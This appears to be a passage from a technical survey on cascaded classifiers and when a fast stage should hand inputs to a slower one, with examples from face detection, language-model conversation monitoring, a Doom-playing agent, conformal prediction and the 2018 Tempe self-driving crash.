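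This saves time because faces are rare. One of the test sets had 507 faces among 75 million windows, or about one in 150,000. The first stage takes about 60 processor instructions. It compares the brightness of a few rectangles, because eyes are usually darker than cheeks and the bridge of the nose. The full cascade has 38 stages and over 6,000 such comparisons, but the average window needed only 10 comparisons.

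The rates of the stages multiply. Suppose that each of ten stages keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and passes 30% of the non-faces. Then the cascade keeps

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

of the faces and passes

$$0.30^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

of the non-faces, about 6 in a million. On 75 million windows that is roughly 440 false alarms, and with 507 faces it is about 48 misses.

Multiplying the stages' pass rates is valid only if engineers measure each stage on the windows that passed all the earlier ones. Those windows are harder than average, so a stage that passes 30% of ordinary non-faces will pass more than 30% of those it receives. Viola and Jones train each stage on what the earlier stages let through, which is one reason the later stages need more comparisons.

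A face that one stage rejects never reaches the next, so small losses add up. With 38 stages that each kept 99% of faces, the detector would find only 68%. Finding 90% would require each stage to keep about 99.7%. Viola and Jones therefore lower each stage's threshold until nearly all faces pass, and accept more false positives in return. Their first stage kept every face in the validation data while passing 40% of the non-faces. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004) reports that such a filter kept 99% of faces on a large data set, so a perfect validation result did not rule out later misses.

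In a safety system, it matters which label the fast stage can make final. A pedestrian detector of this kind would let the fast stage make "no pedestrian" final, so even a perfect slow stage couldn't recover a person the fast stage had missed. Engineers could reverse the roles, so that the car reacts to "pedestrian" at once and the slow stage has to confirm "no pedestrian". But most image windows contain no pedestrian, so nearly all of them would go to the slow stage and the cascade would save almost no time.

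### Confidence and expected benefit

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every hand-over. But if the slow stage can also be wrong, the real penalty depends on how likely it is to err on that input. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out the best rule for this case.

Let $p_{\text{fast}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{slow}}(x)$ be the probabilities that each stage's answer to input $x$ is right, and let $c$ be the cost of running the slow stage, on a scale where an error costs 1. Accepting costs $1 - p_{\text{fast}}(x)$ on average. Handing over costs $c + 1 - p_{\text{slow}}(x)$. The system should therefore hand over when

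$$p_{\text{slow}}(x) - p_{\text{fast}}(x) > c.$$

If the slow stage is always right, this becomes $p_{\text{fast}}(x) < 1 - c$, which is Chow's rule again.

Suppose $c$ is 0.05 and the fast classifier has a 55% chance of being right on each of two images. The slow stage has a 95% chance of being right on the first, so handing it over gains 40 percentage points. It has only a 50% chance on the second, so handing that one over takes time and makes a right answer less likely. On a third image, the fast classifier has a 90% chance and the slow stage 99%, so the gain is 9 points, which is still more than $c$. No threshold on the fast classifier's confidence can select the first and third images without also selecting the second.

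Confidence still works as a trigger in many cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that it does as well as the best rule if sorting the inputs by $p_{\text{fast}}$ gives the same order as sorting them by $p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}}$. This happens when the slow stage has the same error rate on every input, or when both stages are less accurate on harder inputs but the slow stage's accuracy falls less. If the fast accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 to 0.5 while the slow accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.85 to 0.75, the benefit of a hand-over rises from 0.05 to 0.15 to 0.25, so the inputs with the lowest confidence gain most. The proof concerns true probabilities of being right, and a real confidence score can rank inputs in the wrong order.

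Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which the condition fails, and tested each with image classifiers:

- The slow stage is a specialist. They paired a small general network with a larger one that had learned from all the dog pictures in ImageNet but only 4% or 2% of the others. A confidence threshold handed over doubtful pictures of everything, including many on which the dog specialist did worse. When the larger network had learned from all the pictures, the threshold was about as good as a rule that also used the slow network's confidence.
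- Some labels are random. They gave the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 random labels. Both networks then did badly on those classes, so handing such images over wasted the slow network's time.
- The mix of classes changes. They trained both networks on many examples of some classes and few of others, then tested them on equal numbers. The larger network coped better with the rare classes, which the small network's confidence did not reflect well enough.

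Comparing the two stages' confidence would require running the slow stage on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead run both networks on held-out labelled images and use the results to train a third, very small network, which predicts the benefit of handing over an input from the fast network's probabilities alone. In all three situations, this did better than a confidence threshold over at least part of the range of hand-over rates.

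If the slow network's mistakes can't be predicted from the fast network's output, the learned rule's prediction is nearly constant and the rule amounts to a confidence threshold. The rule also gains little if the slow network's probabilities are exactly right, because the fast network is already trained to estimate the same probabilities. The rule can also overfit: in one dog experiment, where the specialist had learned from 8% of the other pictures, a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did well on its training data but poorly on new images.

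The best rule also has a problem in safety-critical systems. It chooses only between the fast answer and the slow answer, so when both are likely to be wrong, it keeps the fast answer and avoids a hand-over. That makes sense for a photo service, but a car should take the conservative default instead. This requires knowing how likely the better answer is to be right, as well as how much the two answers differ in their chances of being right.

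### Predicting the benefit from inside the model

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to monitoring a language model. The fast classifier is a probe, a small model that uses the internal activations of the language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to label each conversation as high-stakes or low-stakes. The slow stage is Gemma-3-27B-IT, a much larger language model that reads the conversation itself.

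Pona and colleagues define the delegation value of an input $x$ with true class $y$ as

$$v(x, y) = P_{\text{slow}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{fast}}(y \mid x),$$

the slow model's probability for the true class minus the fast model's. A positive value means that the slow answer is closer to the truth. Because the true class is unknown in use, they train a second probe to predict $v$ from the same activations, using labelled examples on which both models have already run. The system hands an input over if the predicted value is above a threshold. It can decide on each input as it arrives, which a content filter needs.

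The tests used four data sets: conversations about online harm (Anthropic), clinical notes (MTSamples), dialogues between doctors and patients (MTS-Dialog), and exchanges in which a model uses software tools (ToolACE). Of the 1,586 test examples, half were used to choose thresholds and half for evaluation. The comparison method, from McKenzie and colleagues (2025), collects a batch of inputs and hands over a fixed number of the most uncertain ones.

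When the system could hand over at most 35% of inputs, its accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than the comparison method's, and its AUROC was 4.0 points higher. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes input scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Nearly all of the gain came from the choice of inputs. When both methods handed over a fixed number from each batch, predicted value still beat uncertainty by 3.8 and 2.8 points.

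The predictions were far from precise. With the large slow model, their rank correlation with the true delegation value was only 0.33. The results by data set, at a budget of 20%, suggest how such rough predictions can help:

| Data set | Average value, all inputs | Handed over by predicted value | Their average value | Handed over by uncertainty | Their average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online harm | +0.24 | 31.8% | +0.47 | 11.4% | +0.49 |
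| MTSamples | +0.10 | 8.0% | +0.38 | 14.5% | +0.12 |
| MTS-Dialog | +0.14 | 31.5% | +0.25 | 11.3% | +0.33 |
| ToolACE | +0.09 | 7.5% | +0.30 | 35.3% | +0.16 |

On two of the four data sets, the inputs selected by uncertainty benefited slightly more on average from the slow model. But selecting by uncertainty used much of the budget on the tool exchanges, where the slow model helped least. The second probe sent more of the online-harm conversations and medical dialogues to the slow model, even though it was not given the data set each input came from.

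The comparison slightly favours the new method because the second probe was trained on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four sources as the test data, while the first was trained only on synthetic conversations. Retraining the fast classifier on those examples might have closed part of the gap.

#### Two conversations

Pona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cases, using simpler probes and a budget of 20%. The first is a wrist radiology report whose true label is "low-stakes". The fast probe correctly scored it 0.051 for high stakes, while the slow model wrongly scored it almost 1. The uncertainty method handed the report to the slow model, which made the answer worse. The second probe predicted a value of −0.66 and kept the fast answer.

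A score of 0.051 does not look very uncertain. The comparison method measures uncertainty by how close a score is to the middle of the ranking, because the fast probe is badly calibrated and its raw scores are not very informative. A plain confidence threshold of 0.9 would have kept the fast answer too, so this case is weaker evidence against using confidence than it first appears.

The second case is more important for safety. A user asked how to damage somebody's car, and the chatbot explained how. The fast probe was almost certain that the conversation was low-stakes, so the uncertainty method did not hand it to the slow model. The second probe predicted that the slow model would do better, and the slow model labelled the conversation correctly. Catching this error with a threshold on the fast probe's confidence would have meant handing over nearly every conversation. A predictor that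 reads the activations can sometimes catch such an error because the activations contain more information than the final score.

#### A slow stage that is worse on average

Pona and colleagues repeated the test with a weak slow stage, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which did worse than the fast probe. The average delegation value was negative on all four data sets. The inputs that the second probe selected still had a positive average value on each data set, although on the clinical notes this held in only two of three training runs. At the 35% budget, accuracy was 6.6 points higher and AUROC 4.4 points higher than with the comparison method.

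The system also handed over only about 35% of inputs, even when the budget allowed 80%. A method with a fixed quota has to use all of it. If the slow answer replaces the fast one and the quota reaches 100%, then however well such a method ranks the inputs, it performs exactly as well as the weak model on its own.

#### What the guarantee covers

The thresholds come from Learn-then-Test, which can guarantee either a maximum hand-over rate or a minimum accuracy. Pona and colleagues checked the accuracy guarantee on 500 random splits of the data, with a target of 80% accuracy (78% for the weak slow stage) and a permitted failure rate of 10%. Across four types of probe, the chosen threshold missed the target in 4.2% to 6.4% of splits. Thresholds picked only because their observed accuracy met the target missed it in 41.2% to 47.2% of splits.

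The procedure was reliable, but with the main type of probe and the strong slow stage, it found no acceptable threshold in 34% of trials. When it did find one, the system handed over 45.2% of inputs on average, compared with 20.8% for the simple method. Trials without a threshold also count as successes under the 10% limit. This probe failed in 5.6% of all trials, or about 8.5% of those that produced a threshold. With one simpler probe and the weak slow stage, only 18.4% of trials produced a threshold. If the range of 4.2% to 6.4% includes that combination, as it appears to, more than a fifth of those thresholds missed the target. An accuracy of 80% is also far below what a car needs.

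### When confidence is a good enough trigger

A small study using the video game Doom shows how much the quality of the fast model's confidence matters. *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026) paired fast models that answer a multiple-choice question in a single step with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a slower model that reasons before it answers. The questions described the state of the game in text and offered commands such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item or going to the exit. An answer counted as right if it agreed with a program that plays by fixed rules. The main test had 600 questions from 42 games.

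Bailo let each fast model answer the 70% of questions on which it was most confident and gave the other 30% to the slow model. The slow model alone was right on 69% of all questions. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Fast model | AUROC of its confidence | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 30% handed over | Gain over handing over at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
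| Laya, base | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Laya-v3, trained on the game | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.72 | +0.11 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| doomGemma, trained on the game | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.03 |

The best pair reached 0.75, close to the 0.76 that a perfect choice of questions would have given. It also beat the slow model alone, which scored 0.69. This is possible only if the fast model is better on some of the questions it keeps. But the 95% interval for the lead is −0.02 to +0.11, so the lead may be due to chance. When Bailo chose the fast model and the hand-over rate on half of the games and tested the pair on the other half, the gain over random hand-over was still 0.13, but the lead over the better of the two models was again uncertain.

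Kev 9B and Strands Decider were among the most accurate fast models without special training, but their confidence was no better than chance as a trigger. Calibration was also a poor guide to how well the trigger worked, since the two best-calibrated models had only middling AUROCs. For doomGemma the trigger worked, but the slow model was weaker than the fast one, and accuracy stayed the same or fell at every hand-over rate that Bailo reports.

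The confidence of the base version of Laya was useful but crude. The model was right on 98% of the questions where the correct command was to fight, and its confidence on them was high. It was right on none where the correct command was to leave by the exit, and its confidence on those was low. Among questions of the same kind, its confidence predicted whether it was right little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. Kev 9B and Strands Decider showed the reverse pattern, with AUROCs of about 0.75 among questions of the same kind. A trigger can therefore work well by separating harder kinds of input from easier ones, as the second probe in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* partly did. Such a trigger would lose most of its value in a system where every kind of input was about equally hard.

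The result also depended on the order of the answer options. The game software lists them in a fixed order, and the correct one came first in 41% of cases. When Bailo shuffled the options for the fast models, the base Laya's gain over random hand-over fell from 0.15 to 0.07. Choosing the model and rate on separate games then gave a gain of 0.08, and the pair did slightly worse than the slow model alone, though the difference was again within the margin of chance. Across both orders, models with a higher AUROC tended to gain more from hand-over (rank correlation 0.87).

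#### Triggers in a running game

These figures assume the slow model has all the time it needs. The game required a decision every half second, so Bailo used a different gate for live play. It opened when the fast model's top probability had been low for three decisions in a row, or when the player was making no progress: barely moving, failing to carry out commands, repeating one command, or finding no new part of the map. In the main versions, the slow model then chose a plan that could guide many decisions.

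Triggers that use recent history could also be useful in recognition. In the Tempe crash, a rule could have treated the repeated label changes as a sign of doubt, regardless of the confidence in each label.

The live results were much weaker than the offline ones. In 33 games, no version reached the exit. Bailo also ran a control in which the same gate opened but the system followed the fixed command "explore" instead of consulting the slow model. With the typed-decisions Laya, the control covered as much of the map as the slow model's plans and opened slightly more doors, but the player died 2.7 times per game, compared with 1.3 under the slow model's plans. With three games per version, that difference could be chance. The base Laya, the best fast model in the offline test, stood still throughout every game it played alone. It moved when the gate opened, whether the system then consulted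 the slow model or followed the fixed command.

The slow model often chose badly even when the trigger called it at a sensible moment. Closed doors stopped 25 of its plans, and in 17 of those cases it wrongly concluded that the door needed a key. The game's description left out whether a door was locked, so the model could not have worked this out by reasoning longer.

### How selective the trigger has to be

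Uddin and colleagues derive a condition that shows how well a trigger must separate good cases from bad ones. They use it for a gate that reads only the input and chooses a model before either has run. The same algebra applies to an acceptance threshold. If the fast classifier is right on a share $\pi$ of all inputs and the target for the accepted-error rate is $\alpha$, the threshold has to satisfy

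$$\frac{\text{share of right answers accepted}}{\text{share of wrong answers accepted}} \ge \frac{(1 - \pi)(1 - \alpha)}{\pi \alpha}.$$

The more accurate the fast classifier is, the smaller the share of its errors the trigger has to catch. Suppose the classifier is right 99% of the time and the target is at most 1 error in 10,000 accepted answers. The system must then accept right answers at 101 times the rate it accepts wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of the right answers, it can accept at most 0.94% of the wrong ones, so the trigger has to catch more than 99% of all errors. If the classifier is right 99.9% of the time, the required ratio falls to about 10, and the trigger has to catch about nine errors in ten.

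AUROC cannot show whether a trigger meets this condition, because it averages over all thresholds and the system uses only one. In one of Uddin and colleagues' tests, the gate had an AUROC of just 0.57, yet they found a threshold that met a lenient target of 20% and covered 24% of inputs. Even a trigger with an excellent AUROC will fail a strict target if a few of its errors have the highest confidence.

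## Acting conservatively when the class is uncertain

A hand-over takes time, and a car sometimes has to act before the slow stage finishes. It then needs a rule for turning an uncertain label into an action.

### Actions that are safe for every likely class

The cautious action for the bicycle image comes from an earlier proposal. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *PURSS*, start from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that puts common sense into formulas. One rule, for example, sets the distance a car must keep in order to stop if the car in front brakes. RSS guarantees that there will be no collisions if everyone follows the rules, but it assumes that the car perceives its surroundings perfectly. PURSS, short for Perceptual Uncertainty Aware RSS, replaces that assumption with a procedure:

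1. Choose a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. Rank the classes by probability.
3. Add up the probabilities from the top until the total reaches the chosen level. The classes counted so far form the credible set.
4. For each class in the set, work out which actions would be safe.
5. Permit only the actions that are safe for all of them.

For the bicycle image, the probabilities of cyclist (0.55) and pedestrian (0.40) add up to 0.95, so the 95% set is {cyclist, pedestrian}. Any higher level, such as 99%, adds car, and the set then contains every class.

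Salay and Czarnecki also mention the simpler rule of assuming that the person is a pedestrian. A person six metres from the car's path reaches it in four seconds when walking at 1.5 metres per second, but in 1.2 seconds when cycling at 5 metres per second. A car that follows the simpler rule may therefore try to pass in front of a cyclist and hit them, whereas under PURSS it has to allow for both movements.

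The method treats measurements the same way as classes. Suppose the measured speed of the car in front is 30 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1. Salay and colleagues replace the single value with an interval, from 29 to 31 at a confidence level of 68% and from 28 to 32 at 95%. The rule for following distance must then hold for every speed in the interval. If the car in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but only 49 from 28. At the 95% level, the car behind must therefore keep an extra 7 metres.

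### What a 95% guarantee leaves out

If the classifier is well calibrated, the true class is in the 95% set at least 95% of the time, so an action that is safe for every class in the set is safe at least that often. For this to hold, the whole probability vector must be calibrated, not only the top label's probability.

Even perfect calibration guarantees error rates only on average. Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 images a probability of 0.97 for cyclist, so the 95% set contains only "cyclist", and 9,700 of the images show cyclists. If 600 of the images come from night driving and include all 300 errors, the set is wrong for half of the night images. The 95% guarantee still holds because it applies to the average over day and night images together.

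Video adds another problem because errors in successive frames are correlated. The true class may be missing from every set during an encounter, and combining frames does not help when that happens. If the errors were independent, a camera recording 30 frames a second would have only a 21% chance of including the true class in every set for one second, but software could correct most of the errors by combining frames.

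A level of 95% is also far too low for a vehicle, since it allows one unsafe action in 20. Czarnecki's 2019 slides, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, give examples of stricter requirements. He permits an error probability of $10^{-9}$ for the most important question, whether something is obstructing the lane. Whether the obstruction is stationary or a moving vehicle matters less, so he permits $10^{-4}$ and requires an answer only 90% of the time. A car that detects an obstruction but cannot classify it can still stop. It needs the class only to decide whether it may follow the object instead.

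Splitting the question helps because the coarse question is easier than choosing among many classes. It does not make an error rate of $10^{-9}$ testable, since by the rule of three the test would need about 3 billion independent cases without an error. Czarnecki concluded that engineers could not yet assure machine learning to the level that collision avoidance requires. He considered machine learning useful for reducing risk further ahead, for example by slowing down early.

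Salay and colleagues point out that engineers can make the car safer by raising the confidence level, but the car will then make slower progress. This is true only if the smallest probabilities are accurate, because they determine which classes the set leaves out when the confidence level is very high. A neural network never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, so at a high enough level the set contains every class on the list. If the list includes "stationary obstacle", the car may then have to stop for every plastic bag.

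### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction builds sets of classes from any classifier, whether it is calibrated or not. Instead of calibration, it requires that the labelled examples and the new input are exchangeable. With 999 labelled images that played no part in training, a common version works as follows for a target of 95%:

1. For each image, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
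2. Sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new image, include every class whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff.

The set contains the true class whenever the new image's score is at or below the cutoff. If the new image is exchangeable with the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 950 with a probability of 95%. With $n$ examples and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score with rank

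$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

With a cutoff of 0.70, the set for the bicycle image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.30, here cyclist and pedestrian. With a cutoff of 0.50, it contains only cyclist, although pedestrian has a probability of 0.40. The sets would still include the true class for 95% of images overall, because higher coverage on easy images can offset lower coverage on hard ones. A score that adds up the probabilities from the most probable class down to the true class reduces this problem. The resulting set is close to a credible set whose level is chosen from data. An overconfident classifier might need a level of 99% to include the true class 95% of the time.

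Strict targets require many examples here too. For a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 labelled images before it can leave out any class. The guarantee holds only on average over the possible samples of labelled images, so an unlucky sample can give a cutoff whose miss rate exceeds the target.

Driving can break exchangeability, because a car's own actions affect what it sees next. *Perceive With Confidence* addresses this for a four-legged robot that finds its way through unfamiliar rooms. It calibrates the robot's object detection with a conformal method designed to stay valid when a planner uses the results to choose the robot's path. The rooms were static, which makes the task much easier than driving on a street where other people are moving.

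#### Choosing an action from a set

A conformal set lists possible classes without saying how likely each one is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) therefore connects it with cautious rules that look at the worst case. For each action, the decision maker finds the class in the set that would give the worst result, then picks the action whose worst result is best. If $u(a, y)$ is the value of action $a$ when the true class is $y$, and $C(x)$ is the set for input $x$, the choice is

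$$a(x) = \arg\max_{a} \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a, y).$$

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that no other rule has a better worst case if the decision maker knows only the set and its average coverage. They aim to guarantee as good a result as possible with a probability of, say, 95%. They also show that the best sets for this purpose depend on the available actions and do not always consist of the most probable classes. For example, adding a class that calls for the same action as those already in the set raises the coverage without changing the action.

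### Coverage for each class and each action

Sets that include the right class 95% of the time on average can still miss one class nearly every time. If 400 of 10,000 images show pedestrians, the guarantee allows 500 misses, which could include all 400 pedestrian images. Engineers can prevent this by computing a separate cutoff for each class. The cutoff for "pedestrian" then comes only from labelled images of pedestrians, and 95% of pedestrians get a set that includes the right class. The same approach works for groups that the system can recognise beforehand, such as images taken at night. As with Basu's guarantees, each class or group needs enough examples of its own.

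The average over actions can be just as misleading. Suppose a car makes 10,000 decisions, 400 of them to overtake a cyclist, and 300 of those 400 are unsafe. If 200 of the other 9,600 are also unsafe, the total is 500 and the car meets its 95% target, even though three quarters of its decisions to overtake are unsafe. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action the system takes, so at most 20 of the 400 decisions to overtake could be unsafe.

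A guarantee for each action is harder to provide than one for each class, because the groups it covers are not fixed beforehand. The prediction sets determine the actions, so changing a cutoff moves some inputs from one action to another and changes the groups. Zhu and colleagues account for this when they compute a separate cutoff for each action.

The result can be overcautious when a default action is fairly good for every class and a specialised action is excellent on a few easy inputs. Ideally, the system would use the specialised action on exactly those inputs, but doubtful inputs near the boundary can enlarge the sets and make it choose the default instead. On two real data sets, the method still had a much lower unsafe share for each action than earlier conformal methods, with comparable usefulness. The theory covers only a finite list of actions, such as the possible treatments for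 a patient. Steering and braking vary continuously, so engineers would first have to reduce them to a short list of manoeuvres.

### When one error costs a hundred times more

If the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, the system can weigh the cost of each error instead of looking only at the worst case. Suppose that treating a pedestrian as a cyclist costs 100, treating a cyclist as a pedestrian costs 1, and a hand-over costs 2. Ignoring the 5% chance of a car, the expected costs for the bicycle image are:

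| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as a cyclist | 0.40 × 100 | 40 |
| Treat as a pedestrian | 0.55 × 1 | 0.55 |
| Hand over | fixed | 2 |

The system should treat the person as a pedestrian. Chow's rule, with a single cost for all errors, would use only the confidence of 0.55 and probably lead to a hand-over. At these costs, a hand-over is never worthwhile for an image of this kind, because the cautious label costs at most 1. If a hand-over cost 0.2 and the slow stage were always right, handing over would be the best choice whenever the chance of a pedestrian was between 0.2% and 80%. Whether doubt should lead to a hand-over therefore depends heavily on the cost of needless caution.

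Choosing an action from a credible set can be less cautious than minimizing expected loss. If the probabilities are 0.97 for cyclist and 0.03 for pedestrian, the 95% credible set contains only cyclist, so the car treats the person as a cyclist. The expected loss is 3, about three times that of treating the person as a pedestrian. Classes outside the set don't affect the choice, however bad the result would be if one of them were correct. Kiyani and colleagues' worst-case rule has the same weakness, because its 95% guarantee doesn't limit how bad the result can be in the other 5% of cases.

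Expected costs are reliable only if small probabilities are accurate. With these costs, the better choice changes when the chance of a pedestrian passes about 1%. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.5% when the true chance is 5%, the car treats the person as a cyclist, at a calculated expected cost of 0.5. The real expected cost is 5, while that of the cautious label would have been 0.95. For a car, it seems sensible to use expected costs but set a minimum probability for pedestrians, so that an overconfident classifier cannot rule them out.

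### The Tempe crash, second by second

The 2018 crash in Tempe shows what a conservative default has to include. The NTSB reconstructed how the software's view of the woman with the bicycle changed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
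| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software used only one label at a time. A credible set would have kept several, but that alone would not have saved her. The software predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes and that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was, so until 1.5 seconds before impact none of the predicted movements entered the car's path. Even the label "pedestrian" might not have helped immediately, because the system could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only after it had continuously labelled them a pedestrian and measured their speed. A default that is safe for every class in the set works only if the predictions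 for each class include the dangerous movements. The NTSB considered crossing away from a crosswalk foreseeable. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing mid-block.

A conservative default would treat "other" as an object that may move into the lane. With that rule, the car could have stopped without emergency braking. It was travelling at nearly 45 mph and was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. With half the braking force the software was allowed to use, it could have stopped in roughly 57 metres, plus a few more while the braking built up. Even slowing down without stopping might have given her time to cross.

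The discarded tracking history was a separate fault. A cautious assumption about unknown objects would have partly made up for it, but the direct remedy is to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Uber made this change after the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran newer software on the recorded sensor data. According to the company, the software correctly identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake with more than 4 seconds left. The new version also contained other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history.

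The third fault was the one-second suppression of braking. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman, and even at the maximum permitted braking it needed about 27 metres to stop. An earlier slowdown would have made the suppression irrelevant, but the suppression would have blocked a conservative default that started only at the emergency stage. The software was also designed not to brake hard after the suppression if doing so could only make a collision less severe. A conservative default therefore needs priority over any filter for false alarms.

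The Volvo already had a simpler safeguard, its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are a best case.

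### When no action is safe

Sometimes the classes in a set require opposite actions. Suppose a pale object that may be a plastic bag or a concrete block is lying in the fast lane of a motorway, and a lorry is following close behind the car. If the object is a bag, the car should carry on, because braking hard could cause the lorry to hit the car. If it is a block, the car should brake. No action is safe in both cases, so PURSS permits none.

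The worst-case rule still gives an answer. Suppose that hitting a block has a loss of 100, and that braking in front of the lorry has an average loss of 30, whatever the object is. The worst case is 100 for carrying on and 30 for braking, so the car brakes. But if the chance of a block is only 10%, carrying on has an expected loss of 10, compared with 30 for braking, so a rule that minimises expected loss would have the car carry on. Which rule to use then depends on how far the engineers trust the 10% estimate.

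Doctors face the same problem with a stroke, which may come from a clot or a bleed. A drug that dissolves clots can help if the cause is a clot but kill if it is a bleed, while withholding it can leave a patient with a clot disabled. Doctors can usually take the time to do a scan first, but the car in front of the lorry cannot wait for more information.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest restricting a vehicle to conditions in which engineers can show that a safe action exists for every possible set of classes. A slow shuttle on a private road might qualify, because it can nearly always stop. This is much harder to show on public roads. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an analysis of the physics behind RSS, finds that in some situations safety cannot be guaranteed once the calculation allows for the worst case. Conditions that change while a car is braking hard are especially difficult.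 While it waits for the slow stage, a driving system can avoid some of these situations by slowing down before it runs out of safe actions.

### The price of false alarms

Needless caution can be dangerous too. Suppose a car brakes hard for 1,000 doubtful objects, one of which is a person in its path. If one hard stop in 500 leads to a rear-end crash, the car causes two crashes for the one person it spares. The crashes may well be less serious than hitting a pedestrian, but they happen to people who would otherwise have been safe. Slowing gently as soon as the doubt arises does much less harm, and the car in Tempe would have had time to do it.

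In the 18 months before the fatal crash, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed needless braking, so it is unclear whether false alarms caused any of them.

Caution also slows progress. Czarnecki notes that RSS makes a car more conservative than human drivers, for example when merging, where people negotiate for a gap. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets engineers set this trade-off by choosing a risk threshold. The car keeps a margin large enough that the probability of needing a larger one stays below the threshold. In simulated highway merging, adjusting the threshold traded safety against performance.

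After the crash, Uber removed the one-second suppression of braking. The company told the NTSB that the car did not brake hard for imaginary hazards more often than before. But by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of what would happen at the 45 mph the car was allowed to drive in Tempe.

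## What the slow stage does and when it improves the answer

After a car slows down for an object it cannot identify confidently, the slow stage has to supply a better answer before the car can safely speed up again. This raises the question of why a good enough fast classifier could not have given that answer immediately.

### Why looks are not enough

Salay and Czarnecki argue that more training images cannot remove the need for a slow stage. A neural network can in principle approximate any function, but they conclude that one trained only on images of objects can never be perfectly accurate, however many examples it gets. Their reason is that concepts, rather than looks, define a class such as "cyclist". A cyclist is someone riding a machine with one or more wheels and driving it by their own effort. Most cyclists look similar because most bicycles do, and people on recumbent cycles look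 like one another. A fast classifier can learn these clusters, but somebody can always ride a machine that belongs to none of them, and some things look like a cyclist without being one.

They then raise an objection to their own argument. The slow stage gets all its information about the object from the sensors, so it has to reduce every concept to something visible. "Carries a rider", for example, becomes a person above a saddle. If visible features are enough for the slow stage, they should be enough for the fast classifier too.

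They answer that the slow stage can look for different features each time. Suppose flowers on a bicycle's frame confuse the cyclist classifier. The slow stage can call a flower classifier, recognise the flowers, and conclude that they make no difference to whether the rider is a cyclist. To do this alone, the cyclist classifier would have to learn about flowers and nearly everything else that could appear with a bicycle.

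This answer preserves the case for the slow stage but weakens the original claim, because it shows only that a narrow classifier would need an impractical amount of training, not that no single network could do the job. Salay and Czarnecki also accept that the slow stage will sometimes fail when the image contains too little information.

Large vision-language models weaken the practical argument as well, because one such network has already learned about bicycles, flowers and most other things. But it may not apply that knowledge properly to a particular image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on whether a picture showed an animal with four legs. All five were right on every normal picture. On altered pictures, such as a puma with five legs, their average accuracy was 25.11%, apparently because they relied on what they had learned about the animals. *CounterCount*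 (2026) studies the same weakness in counting ears and wheels. A slow stage that checks whether anybody is sitting on a bicycle could make the same mistake, because the usual answer is yes.

More reasoning may not improve the answer. *Position* (2025) argues that current models reason mainly in words, so their reasoning cannot use anything the words fail to capture. In its tests on images that are hard to describe, text-only reasoning could not correct perception errors. Symbolic rules that receive only yes-or-no answers have the same problem.

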